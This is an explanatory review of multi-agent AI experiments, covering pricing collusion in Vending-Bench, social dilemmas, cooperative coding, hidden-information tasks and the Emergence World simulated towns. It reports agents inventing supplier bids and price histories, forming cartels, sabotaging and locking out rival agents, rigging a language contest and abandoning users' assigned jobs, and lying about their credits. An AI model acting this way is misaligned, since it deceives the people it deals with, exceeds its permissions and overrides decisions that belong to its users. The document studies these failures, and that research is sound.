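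The results for later models show no steady trend. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 achieved the highest Vending-Bench score up to that point, but also invented bids from suppliers, broke truces with other agents and neglected refunds. Breaking a truce may be a bad sign in an agent, but it benefits customers if the truce was a promise to keep prices high. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no collusion among those three models in four Arena games. All three still deceived their suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

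The choice of competitors could explain some of these differences. Opus 4.8 joined cartels in the five games with Fable 5 but never proposed one there, so it would have appeared not to collude if nobody had invited it. The three models in the September test might also join a cartel if invited, though none of them proposes one. Running each model against a scripted seller that always proposes a cartel would show how willing the model is to join one.

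It is also hard to know how these agents would behave in a real market, because they often recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". An agent that colludes because it thinks nobody will be hurt might behave better with real customers. But an agent that refrains because it fears punishment might collude more in a market where it expects nobody to check. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to fear punishment by the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics.

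### Social dilemmas with hundreds of agents

A seller that undercuts a cartel helps customers, but in many social dilemmas selfish choices hurt everyone. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* examines three games of this second kind, each lasting 20 rounds.

In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. In a group of 4, a player that contributes gets half a unit back, so it loses half a unit while the group gains one. In a group of 64, it gets back only about 0.03 units. A player therefore loses more by contributing in a larger group, even though all players would still double their money if everyone contributed.

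In the collective risk game, every player gets a payoff of 2 if at least half the group contributes, and players that don't contribute keep an extra 1. In the common resource game, players harvest from a stock that regrows. The stock recovers completely by the next round if everyone takes a half share, but if everyone takes a full share in the first round, nothing is left for the other 19 rounds.

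The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy for each game and then turn it into code. Half of the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested". This produced 9,216 strategies. The programs then played one another in groups of up to 256. Each program received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round and could not communicate with the others. The models were not used during play.

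The prompts worked. Across all possible histories of a short public goods game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. But the same instructions produced different behavior in different models. Gemini's collective strategies cooperated only 39% of the time, and often only if all the other players had just done so. In the common resource game, groups of 64 that used only Gemini's collective strategies got just 50% of the way from the worst possible total payoff to the best, even though every agent had been told to act for the group.

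In a further test, the researchers simulated 512 users who could change their choice of model and attitude. After each set of games, every user compared results with another randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy a more successful one. The pressure to copy was mild. A user switched half the time if the two had earned the same, and at most 73% of the time if the other had earned far more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results depended heavily on how many agents played together:

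| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Small groups do better partly because a group of 4 sometimes happens to consist entirely of cooperative agents. Such a group earns so much that others copy its members. A random group of 64 almost always contains some selfish agents, which earn more than the cooperative ones beside them.

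The 23% for collective risk is slightly below the roughly 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. The lowest possible score goes to a group that falls one contributor short, because those who contributed get nothing for it.

That game is also difficult for well-meaning agents that can't communicate. The best outcome requires exactly 32 of the 64 agents to contribute, but agents with the same strategy can't easily split into those who contribute and those who don't. If each contributes with a probability of 50%, the group misses the threshold about 45% of the time. Raising the probability to 60% reduces this to about 4%, but produces six unnecessary contributions per round on average. The collective strategies tended to contribute too much, so selfish agents could benefit from not contributing without endangering the result.

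In all three games, a selfish player in a mixed group usually earns more than a cooperative one, so people who copy success will tend to become selfish whatever software they use. The drift towards selfishness is therefore not specific to language models. The study's more specific contribution is showing how well each model's strategies perform as the mix of players changes. Outside the study, users might care about more than payoffs, and agents could negotiate or change their strategies during a game.

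### The flooded queue

The same paper gives the example of an online service shared by many assistants, each of which can send requests sparingly or send as many as possible. Anthropic's job-queue test resembles a live version of this. In the run where the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, about one in 20,000 succeeded. A program sending 30 requests per second would need around 22 hours to send 2.4 million, but 30 such programs could do it in about 45 minutes.

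Two explanations for this flood are plausible. Each agent might have checked the queue occasionally at first and sped up as its requests failed, which would be an arms race. Or each might have written the same fast program from the start, as it would have with the queue to itself. Anthropic did not report a baseline with an agent running alone, which could separate these explanations. A researcher could give a single agent an empty queue, then one that a script keeps busy, and compare how often it sends requests.

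Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing resources. Its success would depend on the model and its instructions. But sellers used the same kind of channel to agree on price floors, so a developer can't judge whether communication makes a group of agents safer without knowing what the agents might agree on.

### Many copies, one choice

The 18 of 30 agents that named their code branch "mvp-game-loop" could have done so without influencing one another. If a model chooses that name 60% of the time when run alone, 30 separate copies will produce it 18 times on average. Communication doesn't necessarily make agents' choices more varied. Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive and let them talk to each other. More than half built either ray tracers, programs that render realistic images, or compilers that can compile their own code.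 Those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why this can hurt even a selfish agent. Suppose two cooperating players earn 7 each per round, a lone defector earns 10 and its victim 0, and two defectors earn nothing. An agent might plan to cooperate until near the end and then defect to gain an extra 3. If its partner is a copy with the same plan, both defect in the same round and each earns 0 instead of 7. In Anthropic's test, all the agents defected at the same moment, although Anthropic did not publish the payoffs or say when it happened.

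This result also weakens the hope that copies will cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does. Copies can cooperate this way only if they consider their similarity when planning, and Anthropic's agents apparently did not, even though they could communicate.

### Human-like totals from unlike individuals

A group of copies of a model could resemble a group of people, even though the copies behave so similarly. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared the two by repeating a large human experiment with language models.

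Each player had a place on a network and played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours, using the payoffs in the example above. In each round it made one choice that applied to all its neighbours, then saw what they had chosen and earned. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. The researchers labelled the two choices "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

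They tested nine open-weight models, which cooperated at very different rates, and chose a Llama 4 model for the main comparison because it came closest to the human results. As with people, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference. But the match was fairly loose, with people on the grid cooperating 37% of the time on average and the agents 29%. Because the model was chosen as the closest of nine, it will also tend to look more human than a typical one, and some of that closeness may be luck.

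Individual agents were much less like individual people. On the grid, the standard deviation of players' cooperation rates was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for the agents. On the uneven network, the agents' spread was closer to that of people, but hypothetical players who chose at random, each cooperating with a probability equal to the average human rate, matched the full human distribution better. These random players had an advantage because they started with the correct average.

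The agents also followed different rules from people, whose chance of cooperating depends on how many of their neighbours just cooperated and on what they themselves just did. On the grid, when agents had just cooperated, their probability of cooperating again typically differed from the human one by about 40 percentage points. When they had just defected, their probability of cooperating changed with the number of cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people's. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made the group more varied by replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, the gap after cooperation shrank to about 26 points.

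These differences matter if someone wants to use the agents to test a policy, because a simulation can match the average rate of cooperation and still wrongly predict the policy's effect. For example, a group where everybody cooperates 40% of the time has the same average as one where 40% of the members always cooperate and the rest never do. Excluding the worst offenders would greatly increase cooperation in the second group but not in the first.

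### Telling collusion from similarity

A group's total likewise may not show whether sellers are colluding or merely thinking alike. Suppose three copies of an agent each charge 20 because they conclude, without considering their rivals, that customers will pay that much. Customers pay as much as they would to a cartel, but the sellers have no agreement and won't punish anyone who undercuts them.

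To distinguish the two, researchers first need to know what price competition would produce. If the sellers charge clearly more than that, three changes to the experiment can help:

| Change | Sellers that merely think alike | Sellers that collude |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the other sellers' prices | Still charge the same | Can no longer detect undercutting, so high prices may collapse |
| Give each seller a different cost | Charge different prices if they base them on cost | Can still settle on one price |
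| Force one seller to cut its price for a round | The others carry on as before | The others punish the cut, then return to the high price |

For example, copies with costs of 10, 12 and 14 that all add 50% would charge 15, 18 and 21. The forced price cut is the most informative of the three tests because it tests for the threat that makes collusion profitable. Calvano and his co-authors used it on their learning programs. Anthropic removed the private messages from its pricing game but kept the public listings board and gave every seller the same cost, so its published results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

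Collusion is easier to identify when agents exchange messages. The cartels in Vending-Bench Arena are clear cases because the agents negotiated them in writing. But such evidence may become harder to find. Anderson warns that if developers use another model to penalise collusion while it remains profitable, training may teach agents to collude more subtly or to hide it from the grader.

The distinction also affects what a market's operator should do about high prices. Closing private channels could break up a negotiated cartel but would not affect copies of the same model that independently arrive at a price of 20. Mixing models might help in both cases. Different models may arrive at different prices, and a model that always refuses to join a cartel, as GPT-5.5 did in the five games with Fable 5, leaves customers with at least one seller outside it.

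## Experiments on joint work and conflicting instructions

Agents that work on the same project usually share a goal, unlike sellers in a market, but they can still interfere with one another's work. In August 2026, alongside its pricing and job-queue tests, Anthropic published five experiments on how agents search, build, judge sources, pool what they know and handle incompatible instructions.

### Searching for flaws together

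Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws while sharing a forum. Each had its own virtual machine, and all received the same prompt. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new. When they ran Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for the agents that worked alone. But Anthropic judged that the two groups found a comparable number of flaws per token in the code they both covered.

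A rough calculation makes the connected group look slightly better. About half of the flaws it found, or 133, were in that code. It used 27 million tokens, so it found about five flaws per million there, compared with three per million for the separate agents. Its actual rate was higher, because it spent some of those tokens on other code.

The two groups had only 12 flaws in common, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the methods complement each other. However, the separate agents found only 21 flaws, so the connected group also found more than half of those. If it found the same fraction of all the flaws, that code contained about 230, and both groups missed about 90 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both groups likely found the easiest flaws first.

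The connected agents could both talk to one another and choose where to look, and the experiment does not separate these two advantages. These agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which the forum may have encouraged. A third group that could search anywhere but not communicate would show how much the forum helped. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where many agents can act before defenders respond and one agent can tell another what kind of flaw to look for.

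### Building a game

An agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the work of the others. To study agents that depend more on one another, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each group ran on one of five Claude models and had a forum and a shared code repository. Some groups were told only to form teams, some received a list of roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. These instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players.

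One of Anthropic's two measures of coordination was the fraction of pull requests that the group merged. A pull request is a proposal to change the shared code, and merging it adds the changes to the main version. If two agents change the same lines, their requests may conflict, and someone has to reconcile them. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they abandoned most of them. The merged fraction fell as groups grew, most steeply for these two models.

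The other measure was code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, Anthropic calculated the proportion that other agents had written. It then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files where the agent had written more of the code. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Its scores for the two files are 0.1 and 0.9, so its weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A score near 0 means the agent kept to its own files, and a score near 1 means it mostly made small additions to files written by others.

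Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because their agents hardly touched one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, though sharing was fairly low for every model.

Human programmers also divide software into parts with different owners, so keeping to separate files is not necessarily a failure. It becomes a problem when the parts have to fit together. Because every game was poor, the experiment can't show whether more sharing leads to better software.

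Simple rules can keep agents from duplicating each other's work without requiring any skill from them. An engineering post from Anthropic describes parallel Claude agents that claim a task by writing a small text file, so that the others choose a different one. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) tested a similar system of claims combined with a shared record of tasks. The share of completed work that repeated another agent's task fell from 78% to zero, and the number of distinct tasks completed per round more than tripled.

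### Different tasks in the same code

Claiming tasks doesn't help when two agents have different tasks that require changes to the same lines of code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents such tasks and let them exchange messages. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both tasks. The agents often sent vague, late or wrong messages, and they also broke promises to each other.

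Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, ran a similar test in November with Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models. For example, one user might ask for a list to be sorted without regard to capital letters, while another asks for an option to sort in descending order. Each user's agent rewrites the same sorting command. Each version works alone, but combining them breaks the program, even though a single command could satisfy both users. The researchers also tested tasks in which the agents edit different code but must agree on how the two parts connect.

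The table gives the success rates for Opus 4.8:

| Arrangement | Clashing edits | Parts that must connect |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and both tasks described to each | 56% | 83% |

The open-weight models had similar problems. On clashing tasks, their average fell from 60% for one agent to 19% for two unaware agents.

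The Opus 4.8 agents usually discussed the right piece of code, so the content of their messages was less of a problem than in the earlier study. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before they started editing. Some pairs agreed on a sound design and still failed because each agent left the merging to the other. When the researchers told both agents about both tasks, most pairs put one agent in charge of the disputed code. Those pairs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest.

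More information did not always help. When agents worked in turn, those that could see who had made earlier edits overwrote those edits in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% for agents that could not. They often treated the other agent's work as a failed attempt at their own task. Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that required coordination, so these figures measure how well agents handle clashes, not how often clashes happen.

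### Unreliable sources and unshared facts

Agents that do read one another's messages still have to decide which ones to believe. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the listener could catch the liar by comparing them. For example, if two scouts said a road was slow and a third said it was fast, the listener could suspect the third and discount its later reports.

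Newer models generally did better. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The test was fairly forgiving because only one scout lied. Two scouts telling the same lie could have made an honest one look suspect.

A different problem arises when one agent knows something important that the others don't. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose a destination in an emergency. All four know that:

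- West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies.
- East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers.
- North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it.

North Hill looks like the worst choice. But one agent also knows the river is just below the bridge, and another knows a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, while North Hill can still be reached by its driveway.

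In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

Models other than Claude have the same problem. Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, Li and colleagues found that groups were right 30% of the time after discussion, compared with 81% for single agents with all the facts. Human groups did better than chance on three of these tasks but also fell short of fully informed people, by 39% to 60%.

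More scepticism can't fix both failures. An agent that ignores any report without independent support won't be fooled by a lying scout, but it will also ignore the warning about the dam. Believing every such report would let the agent heed the warning but leave it open to the scout's lies. Li and colleagues found that encouraging disagreement has mixed effects. Telling one of four agents to argue against the others raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 49%, but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31%.

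Anthropic concludes that trust should depend on the source and the situation, as it does among people. Courts, for example, discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness. Agents that meet only once have no reputations to check, so someone would have to build institutions like courts for them.

However, much of the hidden-profile failure seems to happen before trust matters, because agents don't mention what they know. When Li and colleagues made every agent share all its facts at the start, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A milder rule, which required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80%.

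### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The clashing tasks that Mediratta and colleagues used always had a solution that satisfied both users, but Anthropic's last experiment had no such solution. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to convert the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) into different languages, one into Rust, one into Go and one into TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

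Agents running every model quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, blocked one another's access and disguised their own code, and the sabotage became more aggressive over time. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force.** One agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity.** All but one of the agents refused to continue.
- **Truce.** All three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
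- **Not settled.** The conflict was still going when time ran out.

Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or were never settled. Anthropic suggests that the two older models escalated because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview runs, one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done.

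Not every truce was good for the users. In many successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language performed best. In one of these, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then gave up the jobs their users had given them. This ended the fighting, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

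It is also unclear how much of the sabotage depended on the presence of other agents. An agent might react the same way to a faulty script that kept restoring the old Python code, and Anthropic did not report such a baseline. The 120 runs give a precise estimate for this scenario, but they provide little evidence about others, such as one where the agents lack permission to lock each other out.

### Organisations that act less ethically than one agent

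Groups can also go wrong without conflicting instructions. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a cooperative group running the same model. In ten tasks based on cases where US agencies had penalised companies, a simulated consultancy wrote business proposals, such as a plan to increase a bank's profits from loans. In two other tasks, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

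With Claude Opus 4.1, groups scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. Another model graded the consultancy proposals on a scale of 1 to 7 based on the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents scored 2.9 points higher for ethics, partly because they refused more often and refusals received top marks. Excluding refusals reduced the gap to 2.3 points. Human raters also judged the groups' proposals less ethical.

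The transcripts suggest two reasons. Splitting up the work meant that each agent considered only its own part, such as the financial projections, while a single agent had to consider the whole plan. Agents that raised objections also had little effect, because the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Review did not help much either. In one run, a software agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, although its own algorithm was more balanced.

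Agrawal and colleagues proved a similar result, that agents who accept correction individually may not accept it as a group. In their proof, this happens because of how the agents' actions combine, whereas here it seems to happen because no agent takes responsibility for the whole result.

With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working as a group, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task. The researchers found no comparable penalty for two OpenAI models, but this is only slightly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues designed the tasks to set profit against ethics, and they claim only that the penalty exists in some realistic settings.

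### Whether abler models coordinate better

Mythos 5 did best at detecting the lying scout, bringing out hidden facts and reaching truces, which suggests that coordination improves with ability. But Sonnet 5 was the only model to combine high code sharing with a high merge rate, even though Mythos Preview belongs to a more capable class. Anthropic also found that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, because a more capable agent can use force sooner.

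*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether AI agents cooperate when helping has no downside for the helper. Ten copies of a model each held information that the others needed for their tasks, and the researchers told them all to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as perfect cooperation would allow, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

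To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request for information, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks. When o3 had to answer a program's requests, it reached only 15%. The problem was therefore mostly that o3 didn't share information. A small bonus for sharing helped models that had this problem.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, because the correlation across their eight models was only 0.16. But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The o3 result is a clear counterexample to the idea that more capable models always cooperate better, but the study can't rule out a strong general tendency in that direction.

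Anderson notes that AI companies are starting to train models to work with other agents, which could improve coordination without making a model any better on its own. Comparing successive Claude models can't separate the effect of this training from the effect of greater ability. Comparing two versions of one model that differ only in this training would help.

All five August experiments used only Claude models, and Anthropic, which sells them, designed and ran the tests and chose what to publish. Most of the researchers in the study of AI organisations also work there. The results are often unflattering to Anthropic, so it is less likely that the company selected them to look good, but its newest models still did best in several tests. Researchers elsewhere have found similar problems with hidden facts and shared code in other companies' models, but the 98% truce rate has no similar outside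 support.

Even if more capable models coordinate better, there may be less reason to use them in teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same total computing budget. The best kind of team did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. The worst kind did 70% worse on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems. But a developer can replace a team with one agent only if they control the whole job. When agents work for different people, as in the conflict over the Python backend, they have to coordinate no matter how capable they are.

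## Simulated societies that run for days or weeks

In a simulated society, researchers give each agent a character and a place to live, then leave the group running to see what it does. Most experiments on groups of agents instead give them a game to play or a job to finish. Long runs might reveal slow changes, such as new laws, feuds or shared habits, that an experiment lasting a few hours would miss. But the designers make hundreds of choices about the simulated world, and behaviour that looks spontaneous may come from one of them.

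### Smallville and Project Sid

The first well-known society of this kind was Smallville, a virtual town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford built for 25 agents in 2023. Each agent keeps a list of its observations in plain sentences. Before the agent acts, the program ranks these memories by how recent, important and relevant they are, and puts the highest-ranked ones in the language model's context. After enough important events, the model writes reflections, which are general conclusions drawn from the memories. These are added to the list, so later reflections can build on earlier ones. The model also plans the agent's day and revises the plan when something unexpected happens.

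Over two simulated days, the agents made friends, asked each other out and held a Valentine's Day party. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) notes that a researcher had suggested the party. The agents did the rest, and about half the town eventually heard about it. An agent could not have learned of the party on its own, so the news must have spread through interaction. The romance is weaker evidence of new behavior, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people do on Valentine's Day.

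In 2024, the company Altera ran Project Sid, an experiment that put up to about 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. In runs of about four hours, or 12 days of game time, agents took on different jobs, paid taxes and spread a religion. Altera's researchers had written the tax law and planted the religion's first priests, so the taxes and religion show that agents can follow and pass on an institution, but not that they can invent one. The division of labour is more interesting because nobody had assigned the jobs.

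Neither project compared models from different companies. Emergence World, the most ambitious simulated society so far, did.

### How Emergence World works

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a virtual town that the New York startup Emergence AI ran for 15 days each. Every town had ten agents with the same ten roles. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini.

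At each turn, a program builds a prompt from a database of the agent's role, memories, relationships, location and needs. The agent can act only by calling tools. There are more than 120, and many work only in particular places, so an agent has to go to the public library to do research and to the police station to file a complaint. The towns follow New York's time and weather, and agents can search the internet.

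Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by describing its achievements at a regular contest where the other agents vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask for credits or steal them. Any agent can propose a law, which passes if 70% of agents support it. The vote can have permanent effects, such as adding a tool or removing an agent.

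The designers also gave agents tools for punching, intimidating and stealing from other agents, and for setting fire to buildings. The prompt and tool descriptions call violence, theft and arson criminal, but parts of the same text could encourage them. The prompt suggests gaining influence through "physical interactions", which include punching and intimidating as well as hugging. The arson tool's description tells agents to use it "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which a model playing a character could read as an invitation. The instructions for one role, the "conflict mediator" Anchor, are to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation.

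Nothing enforced the rules. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, who later built their own version of the town from the published prompts and logs, point out in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) that complaints to the police had no effect and no crime led to punishment. Emergence AI deliberately left out enforcement to find out whether agents would follow shared rules without it.

### Crime and survival

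The five towns ended very differently:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Constitutional articles added | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the crime totals come from Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*. It gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while Akkil and colleagues count 237 in their paper, and neither document explains the difference. The paper is also inconsistent about individual offenders, attributing 28 fires to the agent Flora in one place and 56 in another. These discrepancies don't affect the broad ranking of the towns, but they make small differences between them hard to trust.

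The Grok town lost all its agents within four days, but violence was probably not the cause. Hyland-Wood and colleagues infer from the logs that agents appear to have died because they ran out of energy, though some still held credits that could have paid for a recharge. The Gemini town had more than three times as many crimes as the Grok town and lost no agents, while the GPT-5-mini town had two crimes and lost all its agents within a week. The Fortune headline for Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, mentioned the Grok town's crimes and extinction together, which could give the impression that one caused the other.

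If so, the extinctions may have little to do with how the agents interact. An agent that fails to recharge in a town of ten might also fail to recharge when alone. Emergence AI did not report a town with a single inhabitant, which would have been the simplest way to test this.

### What a 98% approval rate means

The Claude town passed 12 measures on its first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over the whole run, its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and voted in favor 98% of the time, although the prompt told them not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues regard any approval rate above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping.

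The voting rules may account for some of this. The proposer's support counts automatically, so a proposal in a town of ten needs only six more votes, and it passes as soon as it gets them. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal. If six supporters vote first, the proposal passes with 100% approval even if the other three agents would have voted against it. The high approval rate therefore shows that proposals rarely met early opposition, but not that nearly everyone agreed.

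The GPT-5-mini agents made proposals but never voted on them. In the mixed town, approval was about 55%, close to the level the researchers describe as gridlock. Participation was highest in the Claude town according to the announcement, but in the mixed town according to the paper.

### Deception in the town without crime

Agents can lie without using a special tool, so counting crimes would miss it. Akkil and colleagues looked for deception by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify all 70,489 actions in the five towns. They then checked each suspected lie against records of credits, votes and events.

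In the Claude town, 18 deceptions remained after this check, the most of any town. Most were appeals for money in which an agent told others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, when records showed that it still had some. The classifier flagged another 11 actions in which Claude agents spread false claims as part of declared experiments on how the others would react. The researchers left these out of the main total because whether they count as violations is debatable.

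The checks verified only 12 of the 28 suspected lies in the mixed town. The classifier had flagged some truthful accusations of theft and arson as lies, which would have penalised agents for reporting crimes. Other claims could not be confirmed or refuted from the records.

The same audit found that agents often offered corrupt deals but rarely completed them. In the Grok town, agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, only two vote trades and no bribes went through.

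The Claude town's lead in deception is less clear than the totals suggest. A false appeal sent to five agents counts five times, and the 29 flagged actions in the Claude town came from only about six episodes. The Claude town also ran for the full 15 days, with about 1.2 verified deceptions per day, compared with about one per day in the Grok town before its agents died. The data support the conclusion that the crime-free town still had deception, but not that Claude agents lie more readily than Grok agents.

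This qualification rarely reached the public. Angelo's article presents Claude as the safest model and does not mention that Claude agents deceived one another. Shaastra wrote that Claude agents "stayed honest in an isolated world" and changed in the mixed one. The published audit shows the opposite pattern, with 18 verified deceptions in the Claude town and none by the two Claude agents in the mixed town. If those two had deceived others as often as the average agent in the Claude town, the expected number of deceptions would be about four. But deceptions came in clusters, so finding none could easily be luck.

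### Whether company changes an agent's conduct

Emergence AI's most important claim is that safety belongs to the whole population and not just to each model. Akkil and colleagues use the term "normative drift" for the idea that an agent's behaviour partly follows the norms of the agents around it. They compared how often each model's actions were crimes in its own town and in the mixed one:

| Model | Crime rate in its own town | Crime rate in the mixed town |
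|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The Claude result attracted the most attention. Emergence AI announced that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft". Euronews (2026) reported that the agents contributed to the mixed town's crime despite being peaceful among themselves. ThePrint quoted a Reddit user who claimed to be on the company's team and wrote that the agents "stole and intimidated".

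All of this refers to three actions out of 8,168, all taken by one Claude agent, Kade, on the tenth day. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no crimes.

Kade had also committed no crimes in the Claude town, but it took only 1,826 actions there, compared with 4,122 in the mixed town. Even at the mixed town's crime rate, an agent taking 1,826 actions would commit no crimes about a quarter of the time. The ten Claude agents together provide better evidence that something changed. But nobody burned down houses in the Claude town, so its agents never faced the situation that provoked Kade.

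The episode is closer to retaliation than to the adoption of a local norm, because Kade did not start stealing from bystanders. A model with the same tendencies can behave differently in the two towns because it meets different situations, as Ferrarotti and colleagues argue in their account of training and context. To test whether living among criminals matters, researchers could put a Claude agent in an otherwise peaceful town and have a script burn down its home. If the agent retaliated just as often there, exposure to other agents' norms would not be needed to explain the theft.

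The fall in the Grok agents' crime rate is much larger. At the rate in their own town, the three Grok agents in the mixed town would have committed about 105 crimes, but they committed ten. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to restraint by a "low-violation majority" around them, yet elsewhere they describe the Claude agents in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the town's crimes, so most agents there did commit few. But unless the researchers can say in advance which neighbours matter, it is hard to see why the Grok agents would respond to the peaceful majority while a Claude agent responded to the violent pair.

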